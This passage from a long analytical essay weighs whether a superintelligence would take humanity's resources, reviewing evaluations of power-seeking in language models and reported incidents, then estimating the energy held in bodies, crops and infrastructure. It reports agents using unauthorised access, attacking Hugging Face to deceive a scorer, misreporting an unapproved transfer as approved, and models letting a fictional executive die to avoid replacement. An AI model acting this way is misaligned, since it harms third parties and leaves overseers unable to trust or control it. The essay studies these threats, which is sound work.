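An AI with a *satiable goal* stops gaining from more resources after some point. V is then flat, so taking more adds nothing and the AI is better off saving the cost c. Gallow's example is a Sia who only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no reason to hoard resources or repurpose your atoms, because doing so would only delay the milk.

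This is a real way out, but a modest-sounding goal isn't enough to secure it. If extra sensors, guards and backups would raise an AI's chance of success from 99.99% to 99.999%, V is still rising. Yudkowsky also imagines that training might give an AI a hundred separate wants. If ninety-nine stop gaining from more energy and one always gains a little, their sum keeps rising and the marginal test applies. But the same picture also supports Christiano's side, because an AI with a hundred untidy wants may well have one that concerns people, and it might take only a small one to save them.

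A high *discount rate*, which means valuing a result much less for each year of waiting, makes the Earth more attractive to an AI than space. Suppose that each year of delay halves the value of a result, and that both the Earth and a site in space return ten times the resources put into them, the Earth after one year and the site after five. After discounting, the Earth returns five times the resources put in and the site only about a third, so the AI takes the Earth and leaves the site alone. It would leave the Earth alone too only if it valued a result less than a tenth as much after a year, and even then it might want anything that gives a return sooner, such as ready fuel. Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people, because such an AI might not want to delay its expansion for their sake.

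Limiting a goal to one place, such as a single laboratory, is not much protection on its own. The agent in the Bit Universe burns the human region because everything it cares about is somewhere else. The limit would help if the goal also took very few resources to achieve. A deadline works better, since an AI that cares only about what happens before Friday has no use for a solar farm that takes a month to return the resources spent building it. Yudkowsky objects that a goal without limits is simpler than the same goal bounded in space, time and effort, and is therefore more likely to emerge from training. He offers this as part of a technical sketch rather than a proof. A goal that takes fewer words to describe is not necessarily easier to learn, particularly if the training consists of short tasks.

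A rule against taking would act like a w that no gain could outweigh. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that no benefit could override the aversion, so nobody could be certain that an arbitrary agent would seek it. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than a taste for it, and agents might still be more likely than not to choose power. We can't conclude much from this about developers who are deliberately trying to instil a rule. Their difficulty is deciding what the rule should cover. An AI could respect a ban on killing and theft while buying up farmland or heating the planet, and it might build another AI without the ban. A rule that covered only direct harm to people's bodies would not address the habitat and market versions of the argument.

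### The "go hard" reply

Yudkowsky recognises that his argument needs at least one superintelligence to take all the sunlight instead of stopping after a few gigawatts. He replies that developers will keep building AIs until they have one that "goes hard". He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Training an AI on harder and harder problems rewards it for checking its work, backing up and trying again, and he cites OpenAI's o1, which found a way round a broken security test instead of giving up. Companies also advertise that their AIs will cure cancer and ageing, and he doubts that an AI could do either without being tenacious.

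His clearest example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but fights for every pawn. Someone could build a version that let its opponent keep a pawn or two when it was certain to win, but it would not be simpler. He argues that a system that is good at reaching its goals is, by default, tenacious about them.

The example also shows a gap in the argument. Stockfish would win more often on a faster computer, but it never tries to get one because it searches only through chess moves. An AI can work very hard at a task without having a goal that always gains from more matter and energy. Commercial pressure does not clearly favour such a goal either. A customer who wants a cure for cancer has good reason to pay for a persistent AI, but no reason to pay for one that keeps consuming resources after it finds the cure. Yudkowsky could answer that an AI doing science and engineering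 must make plans about the whole world, so its persistence would not be confined to a narrow domain like chess. That is plausible, but the argument would still depend on whether the AI's goal could ever be fully satisfied.

His claim that a single exception would be enough is stronger. Many companies may build many AIs over many years, and he sees no reason to expect all of them to be easygoing. But the exception would have to be strong enough to take the resources from everyone else, including the easygoing AIs, which is a more demanding version of step 3.

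Yudkowsky's other argument is that a limited AI may build an unlimited one, just as a lazy person who could summon hard-working genies might find that easier than doing the work. Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that agents might "satisfice", accepting any plan that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. An AI that worked this way could build a powerful maximiser and let it do the job. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem but conclude only that satisficing is not clearly safe. Their caution seems right, because doing the job directly would also pass the threshold, and a satisficer has no special reason to prefer building a maximiser. If it has other concerns, it may have good reasons not to create an agent that doesn't share them.

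### Premises the theory cannot supply

An AI will eventually take what people have, however large the universe is, if it gives people no weight, always gains from more resources, has the power to take theirs, and gets back more than it uses in taking them. This conclusion follows almost arithmetically from the conditions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The serious disagreements are about whether real AIs would meet these conditions.

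We can't determine from theory how much weight training would give to human survival, or whether it would produce goals that are never satisfied. Theory also doesn't show that real AIs would behave like ideal maximisers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that exact maximisation is impossible in any realistic environment. They expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how, but they leave open when a more limited system would begin to do so.

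The sizes of r and c are also matters of fact. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that the Earth's living things would not be worth the trouble. For r, they cite about 10 million joules of sunlight a day on each square metre of land, and about 100 million joules of chemical energy in the plants and animals on an average square metre. They give no figure for c.

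## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers can test today's language models, which companies increasingly run as *agents* that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. The tests most relevant to the raw-material argument check whether these systems take what belongs to others, without being told to, because it helps them reach a goal.

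### Written answers

Some tests examine only what a model writes. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks. A second AI model judges whether the tested model's answers contain reasoning about evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims or deceiving people.

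He and colleagues asked in their subtitle whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue such goals. In theory it could, because this training rewards a model for results, and resources and survival help with most results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested the small model OLMo-3-7B-Think using saved copies that its developers had released from every stage of training. Before reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to imitate good answers, the judge found instrumental reasoning in 25.0% of its answers. The rate reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for maths and code that a program could check, and then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end.

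In this model family, instrumental reasoning did not rise steadily with more training on results. The exact rates are less reliable than the direction. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average but only 55% at the peak, which is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. None of the six topics is directly about taking resources, though hacking and self-copying come close, and the models wrote about hacking but did not do it.

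### Simulated workplaces

Other researchers give a model a working computer and record what it does. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models maintain an isolated Linux machine. Each run consisted of ten routine jobs, such as creating a user account that could read certain logs. The models could finish the jobs without extra access or resources, though these would have been useful. An AI judge flagged any action that went beyond what the job required.

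Across 2,800 tasks, the judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers rejected 11 of them. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to about 5.6%. Unneeded resource acquisition, which included hoarding and collecting unnecessary data, averaged 0.87% before the correction. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told one model to acquire privileges and expand its role, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

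Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, though part of this was probably confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, so it sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so a second judge would be useful. Threatening to shut down models that failed too many tasks did not increase power-seeking. Power-seeking did seem to increase with difficulty, as the rate was 8.7% on tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer.

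Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to testing whether models use other people's property without permission. They built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team has run out of credits, and the model can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the model can submit a computing job under an account that isn't its own. They ran ten models through eight versions of every task, three times each, and a program then checked the state of the computer to see what the model had done.

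The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had none. Eighteen of the 86 cases came from the two versions, out of eight, in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Most cases came from three tasks. Of these, only the one with the credits involved taking something from another team, while the other two involved tampering with maintenance or shutdown controls.

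Comparing the eight versions helps to explain why models took the shortcut. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure was open, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, this rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed but useless, models took it in fewer than 1% of runs, compared with about 8% when it was allowed and useful. They therefore seem to have taken it because it helped to complete the task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and not for the extra credits or control in themselves.

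Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 of them the model had taken the shortcut to get the task done. In 74 of those 83 the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. One Gemini model later described its unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report that the work was stuck.

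Tests that put models under heavier pressure tend to find more misconduct. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite experiments in which models turned to extortion in fictional companies, and others in which models often chose dangerous tools under pressure. As a caution, they also note that models frequently sabotaged their own shutdown in one test, but that a later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. It is difficult to tell how much a model's behavior in a dramatic scenario reflects what it would do at work and how much the model is playing the part the scenario suggests.

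### Stopping at enough

A satiable goal would protect people only if the AI stopped when it had enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest game, a model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but once the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models saw these scores after every step and mostly kept the quantity near the target.

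Keeping two quantities steady was much harder for the models, even though neither quantity affected the other. They often played well for a while and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more, up to 325 units in a step, until the quantity was almost 11,000 units too high and the model was losing more than 100,000 points per step. In another game, both quantities could grow without limit, but each additional unit brought less benefit, so the best plan was to balance them. Claude 3.5 Haiku once worked on only one quantity for about 90 steps in this game. A hint about balance helped but did not fully solve the problem.

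This looks like the runaway optimisation in the paperclip story, but GPT-4o mini was losing points on the thing it was maximising, and a good optimiser with the same goal would have stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started to copy their own recent moves instead of following the instructions, but they don't claim to know the cause. The result means that people can't rely on a goal with a stopping point if the system loses track of it. It doesn't show that training produces goals that always gain from more resources. The two models were small and old, each played only ten runs of 100 steps per game, and the paper reports patterns rather than overall failure rates. Nobody else owned anything in the games, so the models had no opportunity to take anything from others.

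### Incidents

In 2024, OpenAI tested o1-preview on a security exercise in which the model had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text. A fault in OpenAI's set-up kept the program from starting. The model tried and failed to repair it, then used access the testers had not intended to give it to launch a new copy of the program, which output the text. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* treats this as a sign of tenacity, which it clearly was. But the equipment belonged to the testers, the model used it only to finish the exercise, and OpenAI said the safeguards it relied on had held.

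In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software when some of the AI agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The three found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

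The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the required way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks. The agents therefore looked for a general way to deceive the automated scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show them how it worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that this seemed to matter more to the agents than stealing the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help one another.

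This is the clearest known case of AI systems treating someone else's property as a means to a goal. The agents weren't in a fictional scenario, and they knew they had no permission. The case also fits instrumental convergence more broadly, since the agents shared information, built common tools and sought more access in order to pass a test. It fits less well with the behavior of some agents, which risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, which may explain this, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training.

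The investigators' account has other limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material, although the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they expect that some mistakes remain.

In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two testing organisations had found further cases from July. One of them, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran security exercises 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters switched off.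 In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and deceived people to win their approval. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the Institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

It is less clear what the models understood in these cases. According to the same paper, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude had intruded on real systems during similar exercises. According to Anthropic, Claude took the systems for part of the exercise because the instructions said there was no internet access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* nevertheless calls this "unauthorized resource acquisition" and argues that Claude continued after its own reasoning had flagged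 a problem. If Anthropic is right, a mistake about what was real explains much of the behaviour, and an agent that makes such a mistake may still care about people it knows to be real. However, the people whose systems it enters are affected in much the same way whether or not it knows they are real.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. These show that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off, but the rate of such incidents can't be calculated without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

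### Accumulation and human life

In most of these cases the agents took things for a narrow purpose, which usually limited how much they took. In the office test, the service was 500 credits short, and GLM-5.1 moved exactly 500 from another team. The activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Many of the agents' runs had also ended by then, so we can't tell whether they would have found another use for the access if they had kept it. An agent that has only 25 turns to finish a job gains little from a large reserve of computers. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last days or weeks, which would give a model more reason to build up a reserve.

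Step 1 requires an agent that gives human welfare no weight, and these results do not show that. Nobody's life was at stake in the simulated workplaces. Lynch and colleagues, who ran the extortion experiments, included one scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) in which a model could avoid being replaced by cancelling an emergency alert and leaving an executive to die. Many of the models did so. This comes closer to step 1 than the other tests, but the executive was fictional, and a model that puts its own survival above a person's life may still give that life some weight. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The agents carried out the attack despite recognizing that it was wrong, which suggests that they gave other people's property little weight compared with passing the test. But an AI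 may weigh lives very differently from property, just as a person who steals office supplies may still refuse to hurt anyone.

Restraint in a test is also weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, as MIRI points out. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, and in 10 of those the model did not take the shortcut. A model may also suspect a test without writing about it, which their method could not detect.

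## Measurements of what people and other life hold

In the marginal test, r is the matter and energy an AI would gain by taking what people hold. Biologists, geographers and engineers have measured or estimated much of it.

### Bodies as atoms

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies, including forest surveys, satellite images and counts of cells in seawater, to estimate the mass of all life on Earth. It measures each group by the carbon it contains, because an organism's carbon, unlike its total weight, doesn't depend on how much water it holds. The total is about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion and bacteria 70 billion. All animals together hold about 2 billion, half of it in marine arthropods, the group that includes crabs and krill. Humans hold 0.06 billion tonnes, one part in 9,000 of the total and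 about as much as termites.

Bar-On and colleagues think their figure for plants is probably right to within a factor of 1.2, but their figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) uses newer estimates that cut bacteria and similar microbes from about 80 billion tonnes of carbon to about 30 billion, which would lower the total to roughly 500 billion. The human figure is easier to check because it is little more than the population multiplied by an average weight. At an average of 50 kilograms, including children, 8.3 billion people weigh 415 million tonnes. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), cited in *The curious case of the Dana platypus*, give a similar estimate of 390 million tonnes. They put livestock at 630 million tonnes and wild land mammals at 22 million.

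Human bodies are a negligible source of atoms. The atmosphere weighs about 5 million billion tonnes, the oceans 1.4 billion billion, and the whole planet 6,000 billion billion, of which living people make up one part in 15 trillion. Nearly 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie beneath each square metre of the planet's surface. Even the carbon dioxide in the air contains roughly 900 billion tonnes of carbon, 15,000 times as much as human bodies do.

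An AI would need energy to extract carbon from carbon dioxide, while fat and protein release energy when they burn. Bodies might therefore be more useful as fuel than as a source of atoms.

### Bodies as fuel

The archaeologist James Cole estimated the energy in a human body to study whether prehistoric people ate each other for nutrition (*Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, 2017). From published chemical analyses of four men, he calculated that the fat and protein in a 66-kilogram man provide 143,771 kilocalories, or about 600 million joules, which is about as much as the body uses in 70 days at rest. The ground receives an average of about 180 watts of sunlight per square metre, counting nights and clouds, so a one-square-metre solar panel that converts a fifth of it into electricity would produce that much energy in about six months.

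If all 8.3 billion people matched Cole's average man, their bodies would hold 5 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). But many people are children, and the total for humanity's combined weight of 390 million tonnes is about 3.6 exajoules. An estimate based on the carbon in human bodies gives 2.1 exajoules, using the 35 billion joules that plant matter yields per tonne of carbon. This is probably too low, because fat yields more energy per tonne of carbon than wood does. Cole's sample is also limited, with only four men and no women or children.

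The uncertainty in these totals matters little in a comparison with sunlight. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth intercepts it over a disc of 127.5 million square kilometres. That comes to about 174,000 terawatts, or 0.17 exajoules every second. On the middle estimate, all human bodies together hold as much energy as the Earth intercepts in about 20 seconds. The lowest estimate gives about 12 seconds and the highest half a minute. The world's energy industry, at 20 terawatts, supplies the middle amount in two days.

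An AI would get less energy than this in practice. About three-fifths of a body is water, and boiling it off takes around 100 million joules, a sixth of the energy the body contains. The AI would also have to find and move billions of bodies scattered over the planet.

Cole's comparison of human prey with other prey resembles step 4 of the argument. One body would feed a group of 25 men for a little over two days, while a mammoth, a bison or a horse offered considerably more meat. People would also have been harder to hunt than small game, because they can fight, run and outwit a hunter. Cole suggests that, given this low return, social or cultural motives explain Palaeolithic cannibalism better than purely nutritional ones. An AI looking for fuel would have even better alternatives to human bodies than the hunters did.

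### All living things

The biosphere as a whole is a larger store of energy. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) compares the Earth to a battery that plants charged slowly with sunlight and that people are quickly running down. The figure of 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon comes from this paper and seems reasonable. Dry plant matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, so the figure implies 17.5 billion joules per dry tonne, slightly less than dry wood gives when it burns.

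At that rate, 550 billion tonnes of carbon hold about 19,000 exajoules, equal to 31 hours of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. With the lower count of microbes, it is about 28 hours. The 19,000 exajoules would cover 36 years of world energy use at the 2013 rate that Schramski and colleagues used, or about 30 years at today's higher rate.

Some of the carbon in living things would be hard to collect. About 320 billion tonnes of it is above ground, mostly in tree trunks and branches, and stores about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 18 hours. Most of the rest is in roots and in microbes in the soil, in deep aquifers and below the seafloor. An AI might dig up roots, but extracting the scattered microbes in deep rock could easily take more energy than they would yield.

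Schramski and colleagues estimate that living things held about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon two thousand years ago and that people have since reduced this by 45%, mainly by clearing forests. They put the recent net loss at about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the remaining carbon would last more than 350 years, although farming would fail long before then.

Fossil fuels hold more energy than all living things and are easier to burn. Schramski and colleagues put the recoverable amount at under 40,000 exajoules, about twice the energy in living matter, and note that experts disagree about how much remains. An AI that wanted chemical fuel could therefore start with coal seams and oil fields, many of which already have mines and wells. Under the marginal test, it might still want the biosphere.

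### Soares's remembered figure

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argued that the biosphere was worth taking partly because burning a square metre of it gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. He warned that the figure was from memory and that he hadn't done the calculation for years. It can be checked against data from Bar-On and colleagues.

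Land holds about 470 billion tonnes of living carbon over 149 million square kilometres. That is about 3.2 kilograms per square metre, which stores about 110 million joules. Each square metre receives an average of 180 watts of sunlight, or nearly 16 million joules a day, so the plants and animals on it hold about seven days' worth. In their paper, Soares and Benson-Tilsen used a lower figure for sunlight, 10 million joules a day, which gives about eleven days. Soares's figure is therefore roughly right for an average piece of land.

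It doesn't hold for the planet as a whole. The oceans cover 71% of the surface and hold only about 6 billion tonnes of living carbon, or 17 grams per square metre. The sea receives that much energy in sunlight in less than an hour. Averaged over the whole surface, living things hold only about two days' worth of the sunlight that reaches the ground or the sea. (This is longer than the 31 hours above because the atmosphere reflects or absorbs almost half of the sunlight before it gets there.)

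For an AI that needs electricity, the comparison also depends on how efficient its machines are. A power station might turn 35% of the heat from burning wood into electricity, while a solar panel might convert 20% of the light. On these assumptions, burning everything that lives on an average square metre of land would give as much electricity as a panel covering it would produce in 12 days. The AI can burn the plants only once, while the panel would go on producing for years. Burning the biosphere would therefore give a quick boost, but most of the lasting value of the land is in the sunlight that falls on it. In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano dismissed even the boost as negligible compared with the time an AI could save by expanding without regard for the human habitat.

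### Land and sunlight

By 2000, crops covered 12% of the Earth's ice-free land and pasture covered 22%, according to figures cited in *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene*. Towns and cities cover about 1%, depending on how surveyors define them. Schramski and colleagues estimate that people have transformed about 83% of the land, including managed forests and other land used less intensively.

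Earth has about 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land, so the cropland covers about 16 million. At 180 watts per square metre, it receives about 2,800 terawatts of sunlight, 140 times the world's energy use. In about 20 minutes, it receives as much energy as all human bodies contain. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20% covering the same land would take less than two hours to generate that much electricity. An AI that wanted energy from humanity would therefore gain far more by taking the cropland than by taking human bodies.

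The wheat itself is worth little by comparison. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the world's crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 2% of the carbon in all plants. The crops on an average square metre of cropland store only about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day and a half.

Plants store only a small part of the light they receive. Schramski and colleagues estimate the planet's net plant growth, the energy plants store after meeting their own needs, at about 2,000 exajoules a year. This is probably too low, because it corresponds to 57 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which is close to the usual estimate for land plants alone. Bar-On and colleagues note that the oceans produce roughly as much as the land. The total is more likely near 4,000 exajoules a year, or 125 terawatts, which is less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth intercepts.

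A classic estimate by Vitousek and colleagues, cited in *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*, was that people take 33% of plant growth on land, and Schramski and colleagues give about 40%. If land plants store energy at a rate of 63 terawatts, these shares amount to between 21 and 25 terawatts. *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* gives a separate estimate of about 30 terawatts, which is reasonably close given how differently researchers count. In some regions people take between 60% and 100% of plant growth. People need only about 0.8 terawatts of food energy, but much of the growth they take goes into animal feed, timber, fibre or unused parts of crops.

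The table below compares the main stores and yearly flows of energy with the sunlight that the Earth intercepts.

| Store or yearly flow | Energy in exajoules | Time the Earth takes to intercept as much sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | About 3.6 | 20 seconds |
| All standing crops | About 350 | Half an hour |
| One year of world energy use | About 630 | 1 hour |
| One year of plant growth on land | About 2,000 | 3 hours |
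| All living things | About 19,000 | 31 hours |
| Recoverable fossil fuels | Under 40,000 | Under 3 days |

World energy use has risen. Schramski and colleagues put it at 16.8 terawatts for 2013, and *Anthroponumbers.org*, a database of human effects on the planet, lists 18. The table uses today's rate of about 20.

Cropland and pasture cover less than a tenth of the Earth's surface, so most sunlight falls elsewhere, mainly on ocean, forest, desert and ice. An AI with a satiable goal might therefore get all the energy it wanted from deserts and leave every farm alone, though it would still have to avoid overheating the planet or disrupting rainfall. An indifferent optimizer that always gained from more energy would have reason to use the farmland too.

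People could also lose sunlight without losing any land. Soares points out that if the AI surrounds the Sun with collectors, the biosphere will freeze. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but nearly all life on Earth depends on it.

### What people have built

The things people have built are their heaviest possession. Elhacham and colleagues estimated that all the solid objects people have made and still use, including buildings, roads and machines, came to outweigh the dry mass of all living things around 2020, give or take six years. These objects then weighed about 1,100 billion tonnes, or nearly 140 tonnes per person. In 1900 they weighed 3% as much as living things. Their mass has recently doubled about every 20 years, and industry adds roughly the weight of all living people every five days.

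The comparison depends on whether researchers count water and waste. Including their water, living things weigh about 2,200 billion tonnes, which human-made objects would not overtake until the 2030s. Elhacham and colleagues also left out demolished buildings and other waste. With waste included, they expect the human-made total to pass 3,000 billion tonnes by 2040 if current trends continue.

An AI would have little interest in most of this mass, which is concrete and loose material such as gravel, because rock of that quality is available almost everywhere. Elhacham and colleagues point out that this material comes from a stock of rocks and minerals orders of magnitude larger. Taking apart a motorway for its gravel would make sense only if the gravel were already where the AI wanted it.

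Metals are a small share of the total, but they are far more concentrated than in ore. Copper ore often contains less than 1% copper, while a copper wire is almost pure. Schramski and colleagues write that people have already mined most of the richest deposits of copper, iron, zinc, gold and silver, and that much of the metal ended up scattered in landfills. Some of the best remaining sources may therefore be in cities and their rubbish. An AI could mine the rubbish without hurting anyone, but by the marginal test it would also have reason to mine the cities.

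*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* estimates that the world's 1.3 billion cars weigh about 2 billion tonnes, five times as much as all the people. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes around 20 billion joules, and melting scrap takes perhaps a quarter of that. If steel makes up three-fifths of a car's weight, an AI that reused the steel in these cars instead of making new steel from ore would save about 18 exajoules, five times the chemical energy in all human bodies.

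Power stations are even more concentrated sources of energy. A large gas-fired or nuclear plant can supply a billion watts from a site of about one square kilometre, or 1,000 watts per square metre, not counting the mines or wells that supply its fuel. A solar panel on an average piece of land produces about 36 watts per square metre. The energy industry also has pipelines, cables and transformers in place, so an AI that took it over could start using the energy at once. Existing chip plants and steelworks would also save an AI the time it takes to build them, and the value of that time depends on how fast the AI's industry grows.

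The inventory can't measure this advantage, because it counts only tonnes and joules. By weight, a turbine counts the same as an equally heavy heap of gravel. These totals also leave out how long collection would take. The energy in living things is equal to 31 hours of sunlight, but harvesting every forest would take longer than that.

These figures also leave out the cost c. Human bodies hold so little that even a modest cost of finding and processing them could cancel the gain, although an AI that was already clearing a city for its steel might collect the bodies with almost no extra effort. The gain from farmland is far larger. One square metre receives about 5,700 million joules of sunlight every year, nearly ten times the energy in Cole's average man. The main costs would be making and laying solar panels and dealing with the farmers.

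## Physical limits on what matter and energy can compute

An AI that took the sunlight falling on a wheat field would probably use some of that energy for computing, whatever its goal, because planning, research and controlling machines all require computation. The size of r in the marginal test therefore depends partly on how much computing a joule of energy or a kilogram of matter can support.

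A computer needs matter, energy and a way to shed heat. The matter holds the states that stand for 0 and 1, such as the charge in a memory cell. Energy switches the machine from one state to the next, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. A computer that produces heat faster than it can shed it will overheat and fail.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases information. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it held before. The derivation uses entropy, which for a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. After erasure it has one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln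 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit of information at 300 kelvin (27 °C) takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Physicists have directly tested Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two neighbouring traps, where the left trap represented 0 and the right trap represented 1. The experimenters lowered the barrier between the traps, waited until the bead was in the chosen trap, wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. They could not fully control the shape of the traps, so some erasures failed. A later team with better control achieved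 complete erasure using close to the predicted minimum energy.

Working computers can't get this close to the minimum heat for erasing data, partly because they have to erase it quickly. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) explains that any erasure done in a limited time gives off more than the minimum. Ordinary computer memory would exceed the minimum even with unlimited time. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements of such memory and attributes the extra heat to the state each cell is in when erasure begins.

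A computer must also keep its bits from flipping by accident. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the limits on very large computers, gives the chance that heat will push a bit over an energy barrier of height E as roughly e^(−E/kT). That chance is about one half for a barrier of kT ln 2, and about four in a billion billion for a barrier of 40kT, which is nearly 60 times as high.

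Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI data centres use in 2026, does about 10¹⁶ operations per second on four-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. That is 10¹³ operations per joule, so each operation uses as much energy as 35 million erasures at Landauer's limit. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient but still far above the limit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that modern computers use a billion times the minimum energy. That figure is about right for reading a bit from memory, which takes around 5 trillionths of a joule, but switching a single logic gate takes far less.

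Much of the gap comes from moving data through wires, which better transistors do not fix. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy used in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current, and estimates that the present kind of chip could reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. That is nearly 500 times what the B200 achieves, though the paper's range for the transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000. The ceiling applies only to chips that discard the energy stored in each transistor when it switches.

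### Computing without erasing

A different design could avoid much of this energy use. Landauer's limit applies to steps that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so someone who sees a 0 can't tell which of three pairs of inputs produced it. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing. In 1973 Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed that a computer could do any calculation in steps that lose nothing. The machine keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer and then runs backwards, which clears the record without losing information. In principle, such *reversible computing* has no minimum energy requirement.

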